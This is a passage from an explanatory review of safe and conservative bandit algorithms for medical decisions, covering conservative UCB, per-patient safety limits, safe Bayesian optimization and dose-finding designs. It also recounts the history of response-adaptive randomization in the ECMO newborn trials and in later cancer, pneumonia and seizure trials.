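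They prove that this algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the performance lost to safety does not grow with time. They also ran a simulation with 100 options, using the tenth best as the baseline. Over the first 1,000 choices, their algorithm never fell below the floor, while the ordinary version without the check did so in a significant share of rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

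A shared total can distribute the risk unevenly, though. Suppose standard care works for 90% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, trying an unknown drug could use up 0.81 of the budget for a mild case but only 0.18 for a severe one. The check therefore allows the drug to be tried sooner on severe cases, using a budget that comes mostly from mild ones. That may suit patients whom standard care rarely helps. But if the drug fails, a severely ill patient whom standard care would have helped loses as much as anyone else.

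### Checks that are less cautious than necessary

The pessimistic check protects people by using worst-case estimates, which can easily be too cautious. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compared Conservative UCB with a hypothetical version that uses the true success rates to check the floor. In simulation, the hypothetical version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. Most of Conservative UCB's extra regret there therefore came from uncertainty about whether it was meeting the floor, and very little came from the floor itself.

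The first improvement is to value past trials by the rewards people actually received, minus an allowance for luck. The earlier check makes a separate allowance for each option, as if all of them could have been lucky at once. Across many trials, good and bad luck partly cancel out, so a single allowance for the total can be smaller.

They also changed what happens when the preferred option fails the check. Their algorithm picks the most promising option that passes, instead of going straight to the baseline. If the check did not yet allow a clinic to try a risky drug, the clinic might still try a milder one and learn something from it.

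Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on 70 simulated problems, each with ten options and a million choices. Regret fell in every problem, by just over half where the improvement was smallest. It fell by a similar amount in a test with real ratings of jokes, where the system had to learn each new user's taste. Both tests involve far more choices per learner than a clinic usually has, so the gain may not be the same size in a clinic.

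An organisation could also relax the floor by checking it only at set times. A clinic that reviews its results after every 100 patients could give an untested drug to the first ten. Even if the drug failed for all of them, standard care for the other 90 would bring the expected total to 45, which is the floor. Garcelon and colleagues found that less frequent checkpoints reduced regret. But in this example, the first ten patients take all the risk before anyone has seen a result.

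The checks become harder when the clinic has to estimate the baseline's success rate too. Suppose the new drug and the baseline drug are identical, but the data show only that their success rate is between 40% and 60%. A check that considers each drug separately compares the new drug's worst case, 40%, with 90% of the baseline's best case, 54%. It therefore rejects the new drug, even though switching to an identical drug cannot lower the success rate below the floor.

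*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by estimating the difference between the two options directly, so that uncertainty they share cancels out. In simulations with 20 past observations of varied options, a check based on the earlier approach fell back on the baseline in 82% of 200 choices, compared with 0.5% for Cheng's. When the past observations came only from the baseline, the figures were 84% and 12%, which suggests that even a better check cannot fully make up for records that cover only standard care.

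### Beyond weighted sums

Many outcomes do not follow a weighted sum. A drug may help at moderate doses and harm at high ones, or work only in patients who have both of two particular conditions. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) develops algorithms that can use more flexible prediction models, including neural networks.

Reliable confidence bounds are hard to calculate for each prediction of a neural network, so Deb and colleagues instead use a limit on the model's total prediction error over time. Their algorithms choose options at random, giving higher probabilities to those with lower predicted costs. Before using an option, the algorithms add up the predicted costs of all exploratory choices so far, the known costs of the baseline choices, and a safety margin based on the error limit.

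Because they work with costs, they replace the floor with a ceiling that requires the total cost to stay below $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's cost. This can give much stronger protection than a floor with the same $\alpha$. If standard care fails for 5% of patients and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the ceiling allows a failure rate of 5.5%. A floor on successes would allow the success rate to fall from 95% to 85.5%, nearly tripling the number of failures. A clinic that wants to limit deaths or serious complications should therefore count those directly.

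In tests on six public datasets, with 5,000 choices each, both of their main algorithms had lower regret than the linear algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues. However, the safety margin in the proof is too large for most clinics. At 95% confidence, the algorithm needs a margin of at least 37 failures before it can make a second exploratory choice. If half the patients on standard care fail to recover and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the clinic would have to treat more than 700 patients first. The tests also used a simpler neural network than the one in the proof, with settings tuned for good performance. They show that the approach can learn well from thousands of examples, but not that a small clinic could use it and keep the guarantee.

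### When success rates change

Conservative UCB assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. Wu and colleagues also give a version that keeps the floor however the rewards of the alternatives change. It counts only rewards that people have actually received and assumes that the next person might get nothing. Past successes still count towards the total, but they are no longer treated as evidence that the option will work again. This protection increases the regret bound, because the safety term now contains $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 400 instead of 20 in the clinic example.

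Even this version requires the baseline's reward to be known and constant. Suppose the newer drug works for 52% of patients, and the clinic now gives it to everyone. Then a new strain of the disease spreads. The newer drug still works for 52% of patients, but standard care now works for 60%. The floor should rise to 54% for each new patient, so the running total will eventually fall below it. The clinic would notice only if it kept some patients on standard care, which looks worse on the evidence it has.

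*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) studies a more limited kind of change. In its setting, farmers try new treatments over several seasons and differ in how much they value outcomes such as yield and water use. The amount of random variation changes from season to season, but the average effect of each treatment stays fixed. Das and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work. Their algorithm can handle a season of unusually variable harvests but has no guarantee if a fertilizer stops working.

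They also apply the floor to each user in each round and count how often the algorithm breaks it. They prove that the expected number of violations hardly grows with time. In simulations with ten users and 1,000 rounds, violations fell to zero after an initial period of exploration, but early users can still get options below the floor.

*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) presents an algorithm that may disregard old data only after strong evidence that an option's success rate has changed. Until then, it follows a trusted learning policy that uses the full history. If nothing has changed, the chance that the algorithm ever departs from the trusted policy, averaged over the possible success rates, stays below a chosen limit. Across 1,820 simulated problems without any change, the algorithm was allowed to depart for only one option.

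When success rates did change, waiting for strong evidence reduced regret by 28% in one set of tests and increased it by 8% in another, compared with a version that could adapt at once. Gulati and colleagues' method limits unnecessary departures from the trusted policy but does not guarantee a minimum reward, so it could supplement such a guarantee but not replace it.

### When results arrive late

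The proofs for these algorithms also assume that each result is available before the next choice. The clinic that waits six months for results treats 130 patients before it gets the first result. It could still meet the floor by counting every pending trial of the newer drug as a failure, but then only 13 patients could get that drug. The other 117 would get standard care, even if the newer drug was already working well.

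Late results can also let the total fall below the floor if good results arrive before bad ones. A lender that counted every loan still in repayment as a success would overestimate how well its new loan product performs, and it could seem to have budget left long after the true total had fallen below the floor.

### What the total allows

A percentage floor permits a larger total loss as more people use the system. If 50% of patients recover under standard care and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a clinic could lose 500 recoveries over 10,000 patients, or 5,000 over 100,000, and still meet the floor. Conservative UCB would usually lose far fewer because it moves away from treatments that prove worse, but the floor does not require this.

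Some researchers limit the total loss directly instead. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives an algorithm whose expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of time. It also describes a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues in which the expected loss stays below a constant. Their guarantee comes much closer to "no worse than current practice", but it assumes that the baseline policy already uses every option some of the time. A clinic might meet this condition if its doctors already vary in what they prescribe, but not if it has never used the newer drug.

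None of these limits on the total protects the individual patient. In the worked example, nine patients get standard care and recover at the usual rate, which keeps the clinic's total above the floor even though the tenth gets a drug that might not work at all. A *per-decision floor* would apply to each choice separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every option chosen to have an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. Under that rule, the clinic could not use the nine patients' results to justify the risk to the tenth.

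## How can an algorithm protect each person and not only the average?

A per-decision floor can stop a clinic from learning about a new drug. Suppose standard care works for 50% of patients, and every choice must have a success rate of at least 45%. Nobody at the clinic has taken the new drug, so its success rate could be zero and the floor rules it out. The clinic then collects no results that could change the estimate. With the lower bound from the earlier clinic example, the drug would need results from about 480 patients in an outside study, with 60% of them recovering, to pass.

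Algorithms that protect each person avoid this problem by assuming that options are related, so that results from a low dose, for example, are evidence about a slightly higher one. They start from an option the clinic already knows is safe and make a pessimistic estimate for each of the others. They then choose only from the *safe set*, the options whose pessimistic estimates meet the limit. As results come in, the estimates become more precise and more options enter the set.

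### Small changes to standard care

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, have in mind a clinic that wants to find the best mixture of several treatments. They assume that each treatment contributes to the result in proportion to its amount. At first, their algorithm gives each patient a blend of the baseline mixture $x_0$ and a randomly chosen mixture $u_t$:

$$x_t = (1-\rho)\,x_0 + \rho\,u_t.$$

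The random share $\rho$ is small enough to keep the expected reward at or above the floor even if the random mixture is the worst possible. In the simulation, the baseline has an expected reward of 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, or 1.79. The expected rewards of any two mixtures differ by at most 2, so a random share of 22.4% can lower the expected reward by at most 0.45, which is the distance from the baseline to the floor.

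The clinic gives every patient the blend. If it instead gave 22.4% of patients the random mixture alone, the average result would be the same, but those patients could fall far below the floor.

The random part varies from patient to patient, so the algorithm can compare people who got slightly more of a treatment with people who got slightly less. Shrinking the deviations protects each patient but makes learning much slower, because small differences are hard to detect. If a deviation is shrunk to 22.4% of its full size, the clinic needs $1/0.224^2$, or about 20, times as many patients for the same precision.

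Once the algorithm has enough information, it switches to the mixture that looks best, provided that the mixture's lower confidence bound is above the floor. In 250 simulations, Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm never chose a mixture below the floor. Kazerouni and colleagues' cumulative method chose mixtures below the floor early on, although its regret grew more slowly at first.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses the same kind of blend but shows that the algorithm needs it less often. The number of patients who get the blend grows only with the logarithm of the total number of patients, compared with the square root in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis. The random deviations cover every direction, so after enough of them the algorithm can establish that the best mixture is safe and start using it.

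In one of their simulations, the baseline had an expected reward of 0.5 and the floor was 0.4. The formula gives a random share of about 7%, and the blends had an expected reward of about 0.475. A stricter floor can greatly slow learning, because the limit on the number of blends is proportional to $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted fractional loss. Halving $\alpha$ could therefore mean sixteen times as many blends.

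Both methods assume that the effects of treatments add together. Two drugs that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together, and the proofs do not account for such interactions. A clinic also cannot blend every pair of options, because some treatments, such as surgery, cannot be given in fractions.

The floor also applies to an expected result, which is an average over everyone who might get the same option. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends the method to a network of learners that all use the same option, with a floor on the network's average in every round. If the learners were two hospitals and the floor was a 45% success rate, a treatment that worked for 65% of patients at one and 35% at the other would pass because the average is 50%, even though the second hospital's rate is well below the floor.

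### Measuring harm separately from benefit

When cures and deaths both count toward a single reward, a minimum on that reward lets extra cures offset extra deaths, as in the earlier comparison of drugs A and B. Moradipari and colleagues give a version of their algorithm that tracks benefit and safety separately. It uses the safety measurements to decide which options are allowed, then picks the one that appears most beneficial.

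Cancer researchers have long treated harm in this way when they first test a drug on people. They look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, at which a chosen share of patients would have a medically unacceptable side effect. Researchers often set this share between 20% and 35%, depending on the disease and the other treatments available, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019). This limits the expected harm to each patient, but it is far from what people usually mean by safety.

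Most such trials use the "3 + 3" design. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one reacts, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more react, the trial stops and the researchers choose the dose below. The design doesn't use results from other doses or account for the level of risk researchers would accept.

The *continual reassessment method*, which dates from around 1990, uses all the results to estimate the risk at every dose. Suppose doctors expect serious reactions in 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% of patients at five increasing doses, and their target is 30%. A common version of the model replaces each expected risk $p_i$ with $p_i^{\,a}$, so a single number $a$ raises or lowers the whole curve. The table gives the best-fitting estimates if none of three patients reacts at dose 2 and then either one or two of three react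 at dose 3.

| Dose | Expected risk before the trial | Estimate if one of three reacts | Estimate if two of three react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 66% |

If two patients react, the next patient gets dose 2, whose estimated risk is closest to the 30% target. If only one reacts, a rule that picks the dose closest to the target moves up to dose 4, with an estimated risk of 35%. A more cautious rule, which never goes above the target, stays at dose 3. Wheeler and colleagues note that the cautious rule gives fewer patients an overdose but may take longer to reach the right dose.

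The method uses best estimates rather than pessimistic ones because a trial this small could hardly proceed otherwise. Even if none of three patients reacts to a dose, the true risk could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, so a rule that required proof of safety would never raise the dose. *A new function for drug combination dose finding trials* describes the trade-off as one between "collective ethics", which favours finding an effective dose, and "individual ethics", which favours sparing the people in the trial.

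If doctors badly underestimate the risks beforehand, early patients can get toxic doses. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* gives this as the reason the original method was not more widely accepted. Wheeler and colleagues put more weight on a lack of expertise and software, and on doctors' fear that they could not overrule the model. They recommend the method because many comparisons have found that it identifies the right dose more often than the 3 + 3 design and gives more patients a dose close to it. Researchers can make the method safer by starting at a low dose and never skipping an untested one.

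### Widening the safe range

A stricter rule is practical when one person can try hundreds of settings. Doctors who treat spinal cord injuries with electrical stimulation must choose which electrodes to use and how strongly to stimulate, and the best settings differ between patients. The SafeOpt algorithm searches for the best settings by moving outwards from those doctors already know are safe.

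SafeOpt assumes that similar settings have similar effects. Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, and no setting may score below 5. At 3 volts, the algorithm is confident that comfort is at least 8. If comfort can fall by at most 2 points per volt, every setting up to 4.5 volts must score at least 5. In general, a new setting $x'$ is safe if some safe setting $x$ satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

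where $\ell(x)$ is the lower confidence bound on comfort at $x$, $L$ is the fastest rate at which comfort can change, $d$ is the distance between the settings, and $h$ is the limit. If a test at 4.5 volts shows that comfort there is at least 6, the algorithm can go up to 5 volts.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that first tests the most uncertain settings that could enlarge the safe range, then looks for the most effective setting within it. This lets a clinic ask only about comfort at first and measure the benefit later. In tests on patients with spinal cord injuries, the algorithm explored a larger safe range than expert physicians did and found better stimulation settings.

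The search can miss the best treatment if unsafe settings lie in between. If comfort is good up to 5 volts, poor from 5 to 6 and good again above 6, the algorithm will never try 7 volts. That is a reasonable trade-off for safety, but "best" then means the best setting that a patient can reach by safe steps.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports a later test on one patient. After 132 initial trials with typical settings, a related algorithm chose 441 of the next 504, and a therapist chose the rest. Each burst of stimulation lasted 800 milliseconds. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers allowed only electrode arrangements that fitted existing clinical knowledge. Harm would be visible almost at once, and there were hundreds of chances to learn about the same person. Few treatments offer such good conditions, and a patient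 on chemotherapy, for example, could not try hundreds of doses.

Even here, the guarantee depends on knowing how quickly effects can change. If comfort in the example could really fall by 4 points per volt, a setting of 4.5 volts might score only 2. Mathematically, this assumption is an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which measures how steep and irregular the unknown curve is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that users currently have no realistic way to derive this limit from what they know in advance. Setting it too low can easily lead to unsafe choices, and setting it too high can leave the algorithm stuck near its starting point.

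*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on such a limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly addresses this with an algorithm that estimates the limit from data and a proof that the algorithm is safe. But tests at a few settings cannot rule out a sudden change between them, so any such proof must rely on other assumptions about the curve. The therapist at the bedside is still an important part of the protection.

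### When harm is acceptable only on average

A treatment can meet a limit on expected harm and still harm many people. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) therefore limit the harm each patient actually suffers. The difference matters most when a higher dose makes the outcome less predictable as well as more toxic.

In their model, a known curve converts the dose into a *dose effect* $g$ between 0 and 1. The benefit, the average toxicity and the random variation in both all increase in proportion to $g$. Write $\mu$ for a patient's expected toxicity at the full dose, $\kappa$ for the size of the random variation, and $\tau$ for the toxicity limit. The chance of exceeding the limit is at most $\delta$ if

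$$g\left(\mu + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau.$$

Suppose expected toxicity at the full dose is 0.3, the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. A rule that limits only expected harm allows the full dose, because 0.3 is below 0.5. But if the variation follows a bell curve, about 16% of patients will exceed the limit. With $\delta$ at 5%, Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule allows a dose effect of 0.5/(0.3 + 0.49), or about 0.63.

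| Rule | Dose effect allowed | Breaches tolerated per 1,000 patients | Breaches expected per 1,000 with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm below the limit | 1.00 | No limit | 159 |
| At most 5% risk of a breach | 0.63 | 50 | 7 |
| At most 1% risk | 0.55 | 10 | 1 |
| At most 0.1% risk | 0.48 | 1 | 0.1 |

A 5% risk for each decision still allows up to 50 breaches in 1,000 patients. In this example there would be only about seven, because the formula also has to cover other shapes of random variation. A clinic that knew the variation followed a bell curve could allow a dose effect of about 0.79 and stay within 5%. The extra caution reduces patients' benefit, which falls in proportion to the dose effect.

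The expected toxicity is unknown at first, so the algorithm starts with the worst plausible value. If the clinic knew only that expected toxicity was no higher than 1, the first patient would get a dose effect of about 0.34. Later doses could rise towards 0.63 as the estimate improved. The algorithm picks each patient's dose by assuming the highest plausible benefit and the highest plausible toxicity. It needs no established safe treatment to start from, because a dose of zero causes no toxicity.

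Dragazis and Pacchiano tested the algorithm with ten different limits, in simulations of 10,000 choices per run. It broke the limit in 0.02% of cases, whichever limit they set. A comparison algorithm that limited only expected harm broke it in 24% of cases at the strictest limit and 13% at the loosest. The researchers did not measure how much reward the stricter algorithm gave up relative to the comparison algorithm. Their regret guarantee also leaves out this loss, because it compares the stricter algorithm with the best policy that obeys the same safety rule.

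They also tested the algorithm on NASA data about ageing batteries, treating the current as the dose, the voltage change as the benefit and the temperature as the harm. They fitted a linear model to about 100,000 records and treated its predictions as the true outcomes, so the test could not show what happens when the model is wrong. They leave tests with patient data to future work.

The model makes learning from small doses look easier than it is because it assumes that toxicity and its variation shrink together as the dose falls. Under that assumption, a tiny dose provides as much information as a full one. In a real clinic, the error in a blood test does not shrink with the dose, so it can hide the effect of a small one. Some drugs also cause no detectable harm until the dose passes a threshold, so low doses would make them look safer than they are.

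Limiting how often harm occurs also does not limit how severe it is. Suppose that on the full dose, toxicity is 0.2 for 98% of patients and 5.2 for the other 2%. The average is still 0.3, and only 2% of patients exceed the limit of 0.5, so the full dose meets the 5% target. But those patients' toxicity is more than ten times the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano's formula would restrict the dose if the clinic knew the variation was this large. The clinic might not know, because there is a 55% chance that none of its first 30 patients would have the severe reaction.

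### Comparing each patient with standard care

A fixed limit can also be the wrong test for a particular patient. A 12-point drop in blood pressure may be a good result for someone whom standard care would barely have helped, but a poor one for someone whose pressure would have dropped much further under standard care. Each patient's result has to be compared with the *counterfactual*, the result that standard care would have produced, which nobody can observe once the patient has taken something else.

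*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates this missing result from the records of patients who received standard care. The method trains a prediction model on some of the records and uses the rest to measure how large the model's errors usually are. The size of those errors gives an upper bound on the missing result.

Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and that the true drop exceeds the prediction by more than 8 points in only 1% of cases. The algorithm then assumes that standard care could have achieved a drop of 18 points. If the clinic accepts a result up to 5 points worse than standard care, the new treatment must lower blood pressure by at least 13 points. That is 3 points more than the prediction for standard care, even though the clinic would accept a slightly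 worse result. A less accurate model would make the test stricter, and the algorithm might keep choosing standard care.

The method limits the share of patients for whom the new treatment falls short. If a clinic accepts 5% and the upper bound is wrong 1% of the time, the algorithm sets a target of about 4% so that both kinds of error together stay within 5%. Comparing the treatment with four estimated results, each with a 1% error rate, would reduce the target to about 1%.

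The records must also represent the patients being treated. If the records come from a hospital with younger patients, Avery and colleagues give more weight to the older people in them. Like any use of old records, this method can correct only for differences that somebody recorded.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemistry simulator and on film ratings, where they could see or reasonably approximate what would have happened under a different choice. The method kept violations below the permitted rate, but only a few of the violations it flagged were real. A clinic could not run the same check, because it would never see both outcomes for one patient. Avery and colleagues stress that limiting the violation rate is not enough for most medical uses. The algorithm becomes more cautious after too many violations, which protects later patients but not those already harmed.

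### Leaving unfamiliar cases alone

Each of these methods needs some limit on how bad an untested choice could be. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers a system whose mistakes can be arbitrarily bad. For each case, the system can follow an existing policy or *abstain*, which always gives a reward of zero. The policy works well on typical cases but may do worse as cases become less familiar.

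They prove that some caution is essential, because an algorithm that always acts on the first case can have infinite expected regret if extremely unusual cases are common enough. They also prove that when every case is far from familiar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average loss per case will shrink towards zero, because it cannot find out whether acting would help without risking a disaster.

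The algorithm draws a boundary around familiar cases and abstains from everything outside it. Inside the boundary, it groups similar cases and follows the policy in each group until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful, then abstains from that group permanently. People inside the boundary can therefore still be harmed while the algorithm learns.

The boundary also widens with the number of cases the system expects. Suppose the best possible result is worth 1, and results can get worse by 1 for each unit of distance from a typical case. With 10,000 cases, the boundary is about 9 units away, so a single mistake near it could lose as much as nine of the best results would gain. With a million cases, it is about 14 units away. The algorithm accepts larger individual losses because the total is spread over more people. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge the related limitation that no single loss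 in their model is irreparable if there are enough cases.

The guarantee also weakens as the system uses more facts about each case. Over $T$ cases, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ with two facts and as $T^{11/12}$ with ten, which is almost as fast as the number of cases.

In medicine, abstaining is often dangerous. A patient with sepsis who gets no treatment may die, so scoring abstention as zero would hide a serious harm. The zero dose in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model has the same problem, because it causes no toxicity but leaves the disease untreated. A clinic could instead define abstaining as handing the patient to a doctor, which is safer if a doctor is available and standard care works reasonably well for similar patients.

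### Harm that appears late

All these algorithms learn about harm only after it appears. Suppose a dose-finding trial treats one patient a week, and a serious reaction takes eight weeks to develop. If the algorithm counts patients as unharmed until they react, it could move up one dose each week and reach the highest of five doses in the fifth week. The first reaction could not appear until about a month later, when patients might already have received several doses that were too strong.

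Wheeler and colleagues note that regulators may require researchers to observe the first patient at a dose before treating others. They also call for monitoring whenever several patients get a dose together, citing disastrous early trials of the drugs TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474. Both precautions work best for reactions that appear quickly. In the example, waiting eight weeks after each patient would show every reaction before the next decision, but a 30-patient trial would then take about four and a half years.

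## What happened when trials steered patients towards the treatment that seemed to be winning?

Slow results matter less when patients recover or die within days. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan believed a new treatment could save most of the newborns they saw with severe lung failure. The treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), pumps blood through an artificial lung outside the body so that the baby's own lungs can rest. The doctors felt obliged to run a randomized trial but did not want to withhold ECMO from half the babies, so they used response-adaptive randomization, which changes a patient's odds of getting each treatment as results come in.

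### Twelve newborns in Michigan

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes randomized play-the-winner, a procedure that works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care (a ventilator and drugs). Each draw decides one baby's treatment, and the ball goes back. If the baby survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, it gains a ball for the other one.

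Babies could enter the trial only if the doctors put their risk of death on conventional care at 80% or more. The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two balls for ECMO and one for conventional care. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of conventional care, received it and died. That made the odds 3 to 1 in favour of ECMO, and they kept rising as the next eight babies all got ECMO and survived. The team then stopped randomizing because the urn had gained ten ECMO balls, the threshold they had set in advance. Two more babies got ECMO without randomization, and both survived.

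Eleven babies had ECMO and left hospital alive, while the only baby on conventional care died. Three of the eleven died later, one after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO and two from conditions they were born with. All three had counted as successes in the urn, where success meant only that a baby's lungs had recovered.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that they had proved ECMO improves survival. Many statisticians disagreed. Ware (1989) reports their main objections in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. Only one baby received conventional care, and that baby was the sickest in the trial. The Michigan team said that at least 80% of such babies had died before ECMO was introduced, but it did not publish the records. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of conventional care.

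Even the standard measure of statistical evidence gave two very different results. If ECMO made no difference, the same baby would have died on either treatment. A statistician can rerun the urn for the same twelve babies on that assumption and see how often chance alone favours ECMO this strongly. All eleven survivors get ECMO in about 5.1% of reruns, close to the usual 5% threshold for evidence of a real effect.

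But most statistical tests treat the size of each group as fixed, so they would count only the reruns in which exactly one baby gets conventional care. In 62% of those, that baby is the one who dies, so the result would be no evidence at all. This happens because an early death on conventional care adds an ECMO ball, making a long run of ECMO more likely. The statistician L. J. Wei calculated both figures in 1988, and *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Proschan and Evans, 2020) cites them to show how hard such trials are to analyse.

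The design also made a lopsided result likely. If ECMO always worked and conventional care never did, there was a 36% chance that no more than one of the first ten babies would get conventional care. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have reduced that chance to 13% and given better evidence, but on average three of the ten babies would have got conventional care instead of two, so about one more would have died.

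### The babies in later trials

Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard hospitals did not think the Michigan results justified routine use of ECMO. In 1986 they started a second trial, in which each baby had an equal chance of getting either treatment until four babies had died on one of them. Every baby after that would get the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional care died, compared with none of the nine on ECMO. The hospitals then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and one died.

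Without the conventional-care group, a comparison with old hospital records would probably have made ECMO look much better than it was. Those records showed that 11 of 13 similar babies (85%) had died on conventional care in 1982 and 1983, so the doctors expected about eight deaths in a group of ten. If the true death rate had still been 85%, the chance of four or fewer deaths would have been about 1 in 700.

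Some of Ware's colleagues argued that the trial should have kept randomizing, because there was nobody to compare the last 20 babies with. The statistician Don Berry took nearly the opposite view in *Comment*, where he used the case to propose an approach he considered more ethical than randomized trials, and perhaps more scientific.

A much larger British trial followed in the 1990s.

| Trial | How it assigned babies | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths on conventional care |
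|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Odds changed after each baby | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, 1989 | Equal odds until four deaths, then ECMO only | 1 of 29 | 4 of 10 |
| Britain, 1996 | Fixed odds | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The British organisers stopped their trial early because ECMO's advantage was clear. If the babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 24 fewer would have died. The Michigan design protected the babies in its own trial, but its evidence was too weak to settle whether ECMO was better for later babies. A more balanced first trial might have prevented some of the later deaths, although British doctors might still have wanted their own evidence.

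*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, a review of four trials, found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56%. Doctors seem to have found the Michigan trial more persuasive than statisticians did, since *The Story of ECMO* calls it the critical trial for a treatment that became standard practice. But the controversy was a serious setback for response-adaptive randomization. According to Robertson and colleagues, researchers made little use of the method in clinical trials for the next 20 years.

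### Cancer, pneumonia and seizures

The method returned in trials that compare several treatments and use Thompson sampling or something close to it. I-SPY 2 tests new drugs for breast cancer, and a patient's odds of getting each drug depend on how well it has worked for patients with similar tumours. In the trial, 115 patients received the drug neratinib in addition to standard chemotherapy, and 78 patients were in the control group. Proschan and Evans point out that 57% of the neratinib patients had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of the control patients.

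Some imbalance of this kind is intentional, because the odds change separately for each type of tumour. But as with old hospital records, a simple comparison of the two groups can mislead if one type of patient does better whichever treatment they get, so analysts have to compare patients with the same type of tumour.

Participants in I-SPY 2 have a better chance of getting a drug that has helped similar patients. The size of this gain is hard to estimate because the trial also drops drugs that do badly and passes promising ones on to larger studies. Robertson and colleagues consider this arguably the trial's main feature.

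REMAP-CAP raises the same difficulty. It is a *platform trial*, which tests several treatments under one protocol and can add new ones as it goes. Researchers set it up for pneumonia caught outside hospital and later extended it to COVID-19. If patients did better, some of the benefit could have come from adding good treatments and stopping bad ones, rather than from changing patients' odds of getting each treatment still being tested.

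Raising participants' odds of getting the treatment that seems to be winning helps them only if that treatment really is better. In ESETT, a trial of three drugs for prolonged seizures, the drugs proved about equal, so a patient's chances were much the same whichever one they got.

Data entry errors can also distort the odds of being assigned each treatment, as happened in a trial for sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. The trial compared one chemotherapy drug, gemcitabine, with a combination of gemcitabine and docetaxel. After 30 patients, the odds began to depend on patients' results, cancer type and previous radiotherapy. *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) reports that staff entered the wrong patient details many times, which substantially changed the odds in two of the four patient groups. The odds still favoured the better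 treatment, but only by luck, because the combination was better in every group. Having a second person check each entry would have reduced this risk.

### Unequal groups give weaker evidence

The precision of a comparison depends heavily on its smaller group. If outcomes vary equally on two treatments, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B},$$

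where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of patients on each. With 100 patients on each treatment, this is 0.020. With 150 on one and 50 on the other, it is 0.027, so the trial would need about 267 patients instead of 200 to be equally precise.

In 2011, the statisticians Korn and Freidlin studied trials with two treatments, comparing adaptive odds of being assigned each treatment with fixed odds of 1:1 and 2:1. They found no benefit from adapting and recommended fixed odds, according to *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, a letter responding to their article. Proschan and Evans cite the same research for the stronger claim that an adaptive trial can need so many extra patients that more people end up on the worse treatment.

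In an adaptive trial, the odds of assignment can swing towards the worse treatment, and each swing reduces precision as well as harming patients. Simple arithmetic misses this because it assumes a steady split in the right direction. With a steady 3:1 split in favour of the better treatment, 67 of the 267 patients would get the worse one, compared with 100 of 200 under an equal split.

Proschan and Evans also describe simulations by Korn and Freidlin with four treatments. Under adaptive odds, a slightly larger share of patients responded, but more patients in total failed to respond. Comparing the totals can mislead because the adaptive trial was larger, and its additional patients would have needed treatment anyway, with no guarantee of a better result outside the trial.

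Robertson and colleagues object that critics have tested only a narrow class of methods, mainly Thompson sampling and close relatives. They also show that an equal split is not always the most precise. If the treatments succeed at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the share of patients on treatment B that gives the most power is

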